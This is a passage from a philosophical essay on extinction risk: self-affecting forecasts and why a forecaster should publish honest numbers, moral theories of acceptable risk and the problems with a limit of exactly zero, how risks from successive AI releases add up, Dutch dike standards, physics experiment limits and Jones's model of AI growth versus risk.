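None of the differences in scores was statistically significant. In a further mathematics test the pessimists did better, but that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for practice scores. A new set of observers who knew the exact figures for the age test still predicted a gap of 14 points, so misjudging how optimistic people had become doesn't fully explain the observers' error. A small benefit remains possible, since by a rough calculation the age test is consistent with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain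 of 9.

Optimism did make people persist. The optimists spent 15.0 minutes looking for Waldo, and the pessimists spent 12.4. But the optimists found only about 5% more Waldos in about 21% more time. The tests lasted minutes, and persistence might matter more in a campaign that lasts decades. As The Psychologist notes, the experiments do not show that optimism is useless as a broad approach to life.

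James's argument is hard to use in defense of a belief that the risk of extinction is zero. His climber is confident that he can make the jump. Someone who thinks there is no risk is more like a climber who thinks there is no chasm and so has no reason to jump. Tenney and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that too much optimism can weaken people's motivation to protect themselves.

### Forecasts that change the risk

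A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe that a forecaster publishes, and *r*(*p*) the true probability once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if *r*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *r*.

Suppose alarm makes people careful, so that *r*(*p*) = 0.3 − 0.5*p* until the risk reaches zero at *p* = 0.6. If the forecaster publishes 0, people take no extra precautions and the true risk is 0.3. To find the accurate forecast, we solve *p* = 0.3 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2.

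Now suppose that alarm does harm. Frightened governments might race to build a weapon before their rivals do, or people might give up on precautions. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) mentions the worry that developing a detailed scenario for extinction could help bring it about. If *r*(*p*) = 0.5*p*, the only accurate forecast is 0.

| Published probability | True risk if alarm makes people careful | True risk if alarm does harm |
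|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |

A forecast of zero is accurate only if *r*(0) = 0, meaning there is no danger once people hear that there is none. This could be true of a panic caused by rumours, but a dangerous virus does not go away because people stop worrying. Suppose alarm adds to a background risk of 2%, so that *r*(*p*) = 0.02 + 0.5*p*. The accurate forecast is then 4%. If the forecaster publishes zero, the true risk falls to 2%, half of what it would be under the accurate forecast, but her forecast is false.

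In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about predictions in economics, proved that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it, provided that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. When the forecast is a probability, the true risk can't be lower than a published forecast of 0 or higher than a published forecast of 1. If the risk changes smoothly with the forecast, the two must therefore be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

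An accurate forecast may exist but be hard to find. A forecaster might publish a number, see how people react, and then publish the resulting risk as the next forecast. In the first example, starting from 0, her forecasts would be 0.3, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.1875, getting closer to 0.2. If people reacted three times as strongly, with *r*(*p*) = 0.5 − 1.5*p* and never less than zero, the accurate forecast would still be 0.2. But if she started at 0.3, her next forecasts would be 0.05, 0.425 and 0, and they would then alternate between 0.5 and 0 forever.

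If people react abruptly, there may be no accurate number at all. Imagine that the government will ban research on the virus if the published risk is 10% or more, and otherwise leave it open. If the forecaster publishes 20%, there will be a ban and the true risk will be 1%. If she publishes 1%, research will stay open and the true risk will be 20%. Any other number fails in the same way. But she can publish both figures, 20% under open research and 1% under a ban, and be right whatever the government does. (This assumes that publishing them doesn't change how well a ban works.)

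Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. If two governments hear that an arms race is certain, both may start building weapons, making the forecast correct. A forecast of no race could also prove correct, because both governments may hold back when they hear it. A forecaster who knew this could choose the peaceful forecast without saying anything false.

### Heeding the worst forecast

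The philosopher Hans Jonas urged people to concentrate on catastrophe in order to prevent it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that we should pay more attention to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. When a decision could end in the worst kind of disaster, he wanted us to treat the disaster as certain even if it is only possible. He meant this as a rule for deciding, so someone who follows it can believe that the disaster is unlikely and still refuse to risk it.

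Jonas also thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster doesn't come, because their warnings may have prevented it. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is angry. He had no reason to be embarrassed, since a warning that works will look like a mistaken prediction. But the city would also have survived if the warning had been a false alarm, so its survival doesn't show that the warning worked.

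Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it. He proposes that we treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of our future and then act to avert it. As Dupuy recognizes, this sounds contradictory, because a catastrophe we avert was never in our future. He wants a picture of the future that will still be correct after people react to it, which is in effect a fixed point. People would prevent a catastrophe they thought was certain and become careless if they thought safety was certain, so neither picture would stay correct. Dupuy's solution is a picture frightening and believable enough to make people act, in which an accident could still cause the catastrophe.

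Jonas asks for less than Dupuy, because people can be cautious without believing that disaster is their fate. Dupuy's method is more exposed to Nielsen's complaint about fatalism. Some people who regard a catastrophe as fixed may work hard to escape it, but others may decide that trying is pointless. Dupuy's method depends on the first reaction being much more common, and philosophy can't settle whether it is without evidence from psychology.

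### May a forecaster publish the useful number?

If alarm makes people careful, as in the first example, the accurate forecast is 0.2, but the forecaster could remove the danger altogether by publishing 0.6. In the example with a background risk of 2%, she could halve the danger by publishing zero. The case for publishing these false numbers is that whatever she publishes will affect people. Most of us would lie to a murderer about where his victim was hiding, and a false number seems a small wrong if it prevents the end of humanity.

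But someone who lies to a murderer has a good idea of what the murderer would do with the truth. The forecaster would have to know how millions of people will react to her number, and she probably knows less about that than about the virus. If she misjudges them, publishing 0.6 could produce a risk of 0.3, the worst result in the table.

The lie also works only while people trust her. If they find out that she adds 0.4 to her estimates, they will subtract it, and her 0.6 will have the same effect as an honest 0.2. They may start to discount honest forecasters as well. A weather forecaster could win back their trust with a record of good predictions, but nobody can build such a record for human extinction.

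Even a lie that reduced one danger as intended could do harm elsewhere. A government that believes the exaggerated figure for the virus might pay for precautions by cutting its defences against asteroids. Like Jane when she makes decisions about her money, the government needs an accurate estimate, which is what the participants in the experiment wanted her to have. The public might also reject a costly precaution if it knew the true risk, and a forecaster who hides that risk takes the decision away from the public.

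A false forecast might still be justified in a sudden panic, if an official knew exactly how people would react and had no time to do anything else. People who forecast extinction over decades are not in that position, and they should not publish numbers they don't believe.

Forecasters can still take the effects of their words into account. A forecaster can choose her tone, explain what would lower the risk, or leave out details that would help someone cause harm. When Nielsen published the text of his talk as *Which Future?*, he removed a section about specific viruses that could cause a pandemic, and told his readers that he had. If Huang is right that scaring people is irresponsible, forecasters may have a reason to speak more gently or say nothing, but not to publish 0% against the evidence, even if they think the risk ought to be zero.

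## Moral grounds for forbidding a risk of catastrophe, and the trouble with exactly zero

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives this example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would say no.

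Häggström wrote shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, and he compares the driver with the company's head, Sam Altman. The passengers know the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI model. The model could also endanger eight billion people rather than the four in the taxi. Unlike Altman, the driver asked permission. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The difference in scale supports that conclusion less clearly than the others do, because a useful AI model would also do far more good than saving five minutes.

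People could refuse the driver for several reasons. Five minutes may be too small a gain for a 1% chance of four deaths. Passengers may have a right that drivers not gamble with their lives. The driver may be unable to justify the jump to each person in the car, or their refusal may be enough. Each of these reasons would rule out the jump, but they support different limits on the risk of extinction.

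### Counting the expected harm

The expected number of deaths is the probability of a crash multiplied by the number of people it would kill, which is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. If one passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, the jump might be worth that risk. By this reasoning, a risk is forbidden only when its expected harm is greater than its expected benefit.

A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. Häggström thinks this should weigh very heavily against releasing a single product. But he won't call such a risk wrong on this basis alone, because the calculation multiplies a tiny probability by a vast loss, and decision theorists still disagree about whether that is legitimate.

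The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why counting expected deaths works better for traffic than for one-off choices. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, the law will almost certainly save lives, because chance evens out over a large number of accidents. In a single choice between a 0.001 chance of 50 deaths and a 0.1 chance of one death, the expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody can say which option will kill fewer people. Extinction can't even out, since no later cases would follow it. One argument for counting expected deaths therefore doesn't apply to one-off choices, but anyone who faces such a choice still needs some way to weigh the probability of a loss against its size.

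Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that extinction is much worse than the number of deaths suggests. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people would say the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and civilisation might then last much longer than it has lasted so far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Häggström uses this number in the earlier calculation, which raises the expected toll of a one-in-a-million risk from 8,000 to 10 billion.

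He still regards the argument as a detour. Some critics don't accept that hypothetical people count, and he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now if AI threatens those alive today. On Bostrom's largest estimates, which include settling other galaxies, even a risk of one in 10³⁰ has an expected toll of trillions of lives, so the argument would forbid crossing a street. Future people can also count in favour of a technology, if it might protect humanity from another danger.

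Expected harm can't justify a limit of exactly zero. If the loss is finite, however large, an ordinary benefit will outweigh the expected loss once the probability is low enough. If the loss is infinite, every option with any chance of extinction is infinitely bad, so a risk of one in 10³⁰ counts the same as a risk of 90%.

### A right not to be put at risk

The driver might ignore you, jump, and land safely, so that you arrive early and unhurt. If only the result mattered, you would then have nothing to complain about. Hansson considers a similar case, in which an engineer sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. Most people think she acted wrongly, and they would say the same of the driver. A right not to be put at risk would explain both judgments.

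The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argued for such a right in 2009, and in later work he explained the wrong as a loss of freedom. If someone lays traps on the paths across a field, you have fewer safe ways to cross it, even if you never step on one. A risk of extinction fits this description well, because nobody can avoid it.

Rights can conflict with reducing expected harm. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman in, because it would be unfair to him and would infringe his rights. But the neighbours have rights too, so anyone who spares the repairman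 has to hold that a 0.1% risk violates a person's rights much less than a 90% risk does.

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small an action's probability of causing harm can be if the action is still to violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. The obvious alternative is to set a limit below which a risk violates no right. Nozick saw a difficulty with this. Under traditional theories of rights, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, and if no theft is too small to count, there is no obvious basis for saying that a probability is. Hansson points out that a slight chance of a serious harm need not count the same as a slight harm, but he agrees that the limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

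### Consent, and justification to each person

A patient who refuses an operation doesn't stop anyone else from having one, but some decisions affect everybody. Hansson observes that if each person could veto any risk to themselves, you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, so everyone would block everyone else.

Häggström reaches the same conclusion from the debate on geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate). Giving each person a veto would amount to banning projects that affect many people, and it would have stopped most of the technological progress that made societies rich. With anything less than a veto, some people bear risks they never accepted. He therefore doubts that the medical idea of informed consent suits such projects. But he still thinks that AI companies need the collective consent of the population, through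 elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

An election can settle who decides, but not how much risk is acceptable. A majority could vote for a 30% chance of extinction, and the voters of one country can't consent for the rest of the world. A veto can also harm people who didn't consent to it, such as someone who dies of a disease that the vetoed technology would have cured.

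Instead of requiring actual consent, contractualists hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the rules permitting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how they disagree about risk. People often take a slight risk of death for a small benefit, as when they cycle to a shop instead of walking. A rule that lets everyone drive on residential streets may therefore be in each person's interest beforehand. But in a large population, someone will almost certainly die because of the rule, and it is hard to justify to that person if many small benefits can't add up to outweigh a death. Some contractualists judge the rule by each person's prospects beforehand, and others by how each person actually fares.

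Neither approach fully captures what is special about extinction. A drug that is certain to kill a random 2% of the world's population, or 160 million people, gives each person the same 2% chance of dying as an experiment with a 2% chance of killing everyone. A contractualist who looks at each person's prospects therefore has little reason to distinguish them. For a contractualist who looks at how people actually fare, the drug is certain to leave victims with a complaint, while the experiment will probably leave none. Either approach can account for Parfit's concern about the end of humanity only if people care about what happens after their own deaths.

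Contractualism can still support a strict limit, because contractualists give great weight to the strongest individual objection. A patient with months to live might accept a 2% risk for an AI system that could find a cure, but a healthy twenty-year-old would have much less to gain and so a stronger objection. Hansson doubts that people in an imaginary negotiation would agree on a limit, because some are more cautious than others. If we assume they all follow the same rule for dealing with risk, that rule sets the limit and their agreement adds nothing.

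### What a limit of exactly zero forbids

In Sarajevo in 1914, a wrong turn and a chance meeting helped to start the First World War. Häggström uses this to argue that whenever he crosses a street, there is some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he puts that chance above one in 10³⁰. A literal limit of zero would forbid him to cross. Staying at home would also break the limit, because P(C | *a*) covers catastrophe from any cause, and an asteroid or a virus could still arrive. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

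A zero limit also doesn't help anyone choose between forbidden options. In the earlier example of the dangerous virus, open research had a 20% chance of catastrophe and a ban had a 1% chance. Both exceed zero, so the limit by itself gives a government no reason to prefer the ban.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) shows that every absolute prohibition has a similar problem. If you must never take any chance of breaking a promise, then no act is permitted, because any act might break a promise you have forgotten. If a prohibition covers only acts that are certain to violate it, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain. A prohibition on killing would then allow someone to release a virus with a 99.9% chance of killing everyone. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose probability of violating the prohibition is above some limit between 0 and 1.

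### Ways to loosen the limit

The simplest repair is a negligible-risk exemption, a rule that people may ignore risks below some very small probability. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for a risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies two problems with ignoring small probabilities. The first is that whether a risk is exempt depends on how we describe it. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a laboratory has a three-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The laboratory isn't exempt, but its managers could list accident, theft, sabotage and flood as separate risks of 0.75 in a million each and ignore all four. The second is that the rule gives no reason to reduce risks already below the threshold, so a government following it would see no reason to spend money on reducing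 a risk from one in two million to one in two billion.

Another proposal is to forbid only unfair or unjustified risks. Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This permits ordinary driving, since most people gain from a system of roads. It would forbid a company from keeping the profits of a dangerous technology while everyone shares the danger. The criterion therefore allows some risks above zero and gives a reason for allowing them. But to tell whether a 2% chance of extinction works to somebody's advantage, we have to weigh the danger against the benefits, and the criterion includes no rule for how much benefit makes up for a given danger.

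Some rights theorists would let people impose risks as long as they compensate those affected. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) finds serious practical problems with both this approach and probability limits. Holm thinks a right against risk seems untenable, because it would forbid ordinary activities, unless someone can explain where the limit lies. Compensation is especially unpromising for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

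A limit could also apply only to the risk that an act adds. Sitting still would then usually be allowed, since it doesn't make an asteroid strike more likely. But crossing the street adds some risk, so the limit would also need an exemption for negligible risks. We would also have to say what would have happened without the act. If ten companies can each build a dangerous system, and each expects another to build it anyway, each can claim to add almost no risk, although together they create all of it. A limit on added risk also never requires anyone to reduce a risk that already exists, for example by deflecting an asteroid.

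The last repair is a duty to choose the option with the lowest risk. This always gives an answer when there are finitely many options, and it ranks the ban above open research. But it allows no trade-offs, so the government would have to give up every vaccine that virus research could produce if doing so lowered the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9999%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories of this kind implausibly fanatical. Adding an exemption for tiny probabilities makes the duty less extreme but brings back Barrington's problems.

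### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

Most of these repairs need a limit above zero. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such a limit has its own problem. In their example, two skiers are about to trigger separate avalanches that will each kill ten innocent people. You can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier who would trigger it. Your moral theory lets you kill a deliberate attacker to save others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is causing the danger by accident. You can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

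Suppose the theory permits a risk of up to 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either one, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%. If the theory applied the limit only to single acts, it would permit killing both skiers with two bullets but forbid killing them both with one. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets could make this difference.

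One reply is to apply the limit to everything a person does, so that the first shot uses up most of the allowance. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was below 0.01%, a thousandth of the 10% limit, a million convictions at nearly that level of doubt would punish about 100 innocent people. The chance of punishing at least one would be almost 100%. If each juror counted only their own past verdicts, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury.

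Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the limit by basing it on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own 8% risk, so you may shoot both. Huemer replies with a case in which a soldier can end a just war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it, killing a million innocent people. Each person in the cities has at most a 10% chance of dying, so a limit of 10% per person forbids the shot but can permit the destruction of a city, which is absurd.

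He also notes that the original problem returns when two acts endanger the same person, though such cases are less common. But every act that risks extinction endangers the same people. If two experiments each have an 8% chance of killing everyone, each of us has a 15.4% chance of dying from one or the other. So even if Aboodi and his co-authors are right about the skiers, their reply doesn't help with repeated risks of extinction.

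In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney would judge each choice separately and allow the pair whenever both choices are allowed. Killing both skiers with one bullet counts as two choices if you could also have shot them individually. If you could only have shot both or neither, it is one choice and the limit forbids it. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks other replies are worse for an absolutist. For example, applying the limit to a whole life would give each person a "moral risk budget". One person could then be forbidden to take a risk that another may take, only because she had taken more risks before.

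Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If the reason against killing an innocent person has a large but finite weight *W*, the reason against taking a risk *p* of doing so has weight *p* × *W*. Two 8% risks then weigh twice as much as one, which resolves the puzzle. But a large enough benefit can then justify any risk, including a high risk of extinction.

### Risks that add up

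Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from the continued development of AI. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If GPT-5 may carry a 2% risk, then presumably GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from other companies may too. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ.

| Releases, each with a 2% risk | Chance of extinction |
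|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 20 | 33.2% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

After 35 releases, extinction is more likely than not, even though each release met the limit. Keeping the total risk for all 35 at 2% would limit each release to a risk of about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent, so we can infer little about the risk of the whole series from the risk of a single release. If the whole danger came from one hidden flaw that made either all the models deadly or none of them, surviving the first release would show that the others were safe, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But if later models are more capable, their risks might be higher, and the total could pass 50% sooner.

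A limit on the total risk is much more reasonable here than it was for criminal trials, because a society can survive some wrongful convictions, try to correct them, and go on holding trials, but it can't recover from extinction. Somebody has to divide the permitted risk among the companies, though. Otherwise the companies that release their models first will use it up, and later ones will have to stop even if their models are safer.

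### When lowering one danger raises another

Aaronson accepts some risk because AI might save humanity from other threats. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of extinction this century is 3% without a new technology. With it, the risk from other causes falls to 1%, but the technology adds an independent risk of 1.5%. The total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.985, or about 2.5%.

If a technology would lower the total risk but create a new risk of extinction, a duty to minimise the total risk favours building it, while a ban on creating any new risk of extinction forbids it. The same conflict arises in defending the Earth from asteroids. In the 1990s the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that people who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. If we required zero risk from natural impacts and also zero risk from misuse, we could neither build a deflection system nor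 do without one.

People who object to creating risks can reply that lowering the total risk doesn't settle whether creating a new one is permissible. A surgeon may not operate on patients who refuse, even if the operation would improve their chances of survival. But refusing to build the technology also leaves other people in greater danger, and many of them might have wanted it built. If the numbers were reliable and there were no third option, the higher total risk would be hard to defend.

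Waiting is usually a third option. In the example, a ten-year delay would add about 0.2 percentage points of risk from other causes, a tenth of the difference between 3% and 1%. If research during those years reduced the technology's own risk from 1.5% to 1%, the delay would make humanity safer overall. The argument from other threats therefore supports building the technology now only if waiting would add at least as much risk from other causes as it would remove from the technology.

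### What people can be obliged to do

Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. No government can reduce the total risk of extinction to zero, so on this principle no government has a duty to do so, or deserves blame merely because some risk remains.

The principle leaves narrower duties in place. A company that can't stop asteroids can still decide not to release a model. It may be unable to stop its rivals, but if governments acting together could, the duty would fall on them as a group. "We can't" sometimes only means that something would be expensive or unpopular, which is not an excuse under this principle. People may also have a duty to create new options, for example by paying for research into safer methods.

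A more defensible demand is that nobody may knowingly create a risk of extinction that they could reasonably avoid. The taxi driver can't rule out a crash, but he can wait for the bridge to come down. Häggström would add that AI developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model, rather than the public having to show that it is large. This version allows people to cross the street, but a regulator would still have to put numbers on "reasonably" and "small".

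## How a permitted level above zero is derived

On 1 February 1953 the North Sea broke through the dikes in the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a committee to prevent another such disaster, and the committee asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. Van Dantzig (1956) gave their answer in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*. Engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, but an earlier government committee, appointed in 1940, concluded that floods have no practical upper limit, so there is always some chance that the sea will rise above a dike.

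### The height of a dike

Let P be the probability that the sea rises above the dike in a given year. Records from Hook of Holland showed that P falls by about the same proportion with each extra metre of dike, so P = P₀e^(−α*h*), where P₀ is the present probability and *h* is the height added. If α is 2.3, each extra metre divides the probability by ten. Let *k* be the cost of each extra metre, V the loss if the area floods, and δ the interest rate. In the simplest version of the problem, a flood destroys everything behind the dike, and V stays the same from year to year.

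The expected loss each year is P × V. To cover these losses forever, the government would need a fund of PV/δ, which earns PV in interest every year. The total cost is therefore *kh* + PV/δ. Building higher costs *k* per metre and reduces the fund by αPV/δ per metre. The government should keep building until the two are equal, which gives the cheapest permitted probability:

P* = *k*δ/(αV)

Suppose each extra metre of height costs 10 million guilders, the interest rate is 3%, α is 2.3, and a flood would cost 10 billion guilders. Then P* is 10 million × 0.03 / (2.3 × 10 billion), or about 1.3 in 100,000 a year. At the height that gives this probability, another centimetre would cost 100,000 guilders and reduce the fund by the same amount, so building higher no longer brings a gain.

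| Change to the example | Permitted flood probability per year | Change in height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 77,000 | – |
| Flood costs twice as much | 1 in 153,000 | 0.3 m higher |
| Flood costs 100 times as much | 1 in 7.7 million | 2.0 m higher |
| Interest rate of 1% | 1 in 230,000 | 0.5 m higher |
| A metre costs 42 million guilders | 1 in 18,000 | 0.6 m lower |

P* is zero only if V is infinite or safety is free. (An interest rate of zero has the same effect as an infinite V, because undiscounted yearly losses would add up to an infinite sum.) But no dike of finite height would reduce the probability to zero, so a government that put an infinite value on the area would have to spend everything it had on dikes and still could not meet its target.

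The expected yearly loss, P* × V, equals *k*δ/α under this formula, so the permitted probability should fall as a country gets richer and V grows. Van Dantzig included economic growth in a fuller version of his model, but his solution returned the dikes to the same flood probability each time they were raised. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls that solution "both incomplete and wrong". Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* explains that, with economic growth, the government should instead keep the expected loss within a constant range. Dutch law nevertheless came to specify fixed probabilities, from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 around Amsterdam and Rotterdam. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* traces these standards to van Dantzig's work.

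V is hard to determine because floods kill people. The seventeenth-century economist William Petty had valued a human life at £69, but van Dantzig did not want to set a price. He considered using what the state already paid to save lives at railway crossings and in factories, but these amounts varied greatly and were largest for dangers that had caught the public's imagination. As an experiment, he doubled the figure for material losses. The 1953 flood cost 1.5 to 2 billion guilders and killed about 1,800 people, so doubling would value each death at about a million guilders. Van Dantzig wrote 100,000 instead, and thought even that far too high to serve as a general norm. Yet in the example above, doubling V raises the dike by only 30 centimetres.

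Van Dantzig concluded that the responsible authorities, not scientists, had to choose the multiplier for human lives. He admitted that scientists make part of this decision without announcing it when they choose values for the other poorly known quantities.

### Limits for physics experiments

Physicists have faced a version of this problem in which V includes all of humanity. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) discusses a limit attributed to Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower.

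Probably no one made such a calculation. In the project's report on the danger, the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave good reasons to think that a reaction in the air's nitrogen would not spread, but according to Kent they gave no probability and nothing from which to derive one. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. In 2000 Hans Bethe, another leading physicist on the project, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent infers that Compton did give the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck. That is weak evidence, since Compton may not have thought a magazine article worth correcting.

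The report ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable", which Häggström takes as a sign that the project's leaders went ahead without being sure. But he dates the report to 1946, the year after the test, so it is only indirect evidence of what they believed when they decided to run the test.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Someone might have accepted that to end a war that was killing millions, but it is much harder to accept for a commercial product, which is why Häggström gives so much weight to the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk today.

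Kent himself writes about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which some people feared might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Two groups of physicists used the survival of the Moon and the stars to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group's main bound was 2 in 100 million over ten years. With six billion people alive, that meant up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The other group at first described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. These were upper bounds, not estimates, and Kent accepts that the true risk may well have been zero.

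To find an acceptable limit, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people at one in a million a year. An accident that killed six billion would be about a billion times worse, so the permitted probability should be about a billion times smaller, or one in 10¹⁵ a year. Kent then supposed that ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. Counting their lives makes extinction about ten million times worse again, which lowers the limit to one in 10²² a year.

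As in the dike formula, Kent keeps the expected loss constant. But regulators may also have wanted to protect each individual from a risk above one in a million. An annual extinction risk of one in a million would expose each person to the same risk, which is within that limit. The same rules could therefore support a limit on extinction risk of one in a million or one in 10¹⁵, depending on whether regulators care about each person's risk or the total number of deaths.

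Kent's limits also leave out benefits. His comparison with 120 certain deaths avoids this objection, because people who reject those deaths have already weighed them against the value of the physics. He concedes that one in 10¹⁵ may be too strict, because an experiment could have a greater chance than that of leading to a discovery that saves many lives.

Some physicists preferred to compare the risk with natural ones. A large asteroid might cause human extinction with a probability of about one in a billion a year, so they proposed accepting any artificial risk below that level. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

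### What economic growth could be worth

Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% is vastly higher than Kent's limits. According to Häggström, Aaronson treats the number as a matter of individual judgement. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström says only that his own parameter is far above one in 10³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He warns against applying the 2% to each new model, but doesn't settle whether 2% is a reasonable limit for the total risk.

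*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows what someone would have to value to accept a risk of that size. In its first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. The first year's risk is therefore an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. If the risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and society should never start using the AI.

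As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. When it is worth ten times their consumption, a 1% risk cancels the benefit of the growth, and they should stop taking the risk. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people are. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

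With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

In Jones's second model, humanity faces a single risk of extinction at the start and, if it survives, has faster economic growth afterward. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The "infinite consumption" columns show the extreme case where AI immediately gives everyone unlimited wealth. In the "longer lives" columns, AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

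| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because wellbeing has an upper limit. On the scale Jones uses, that limit is 7 and an average American is already at 6, so unlimited consumption can add only 1. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, the highest acceptable risk would be one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would gradually bring them closer to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

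Longer lives are more valuable because their value isn't capped in the same way. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who wants to maximise total years lived would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

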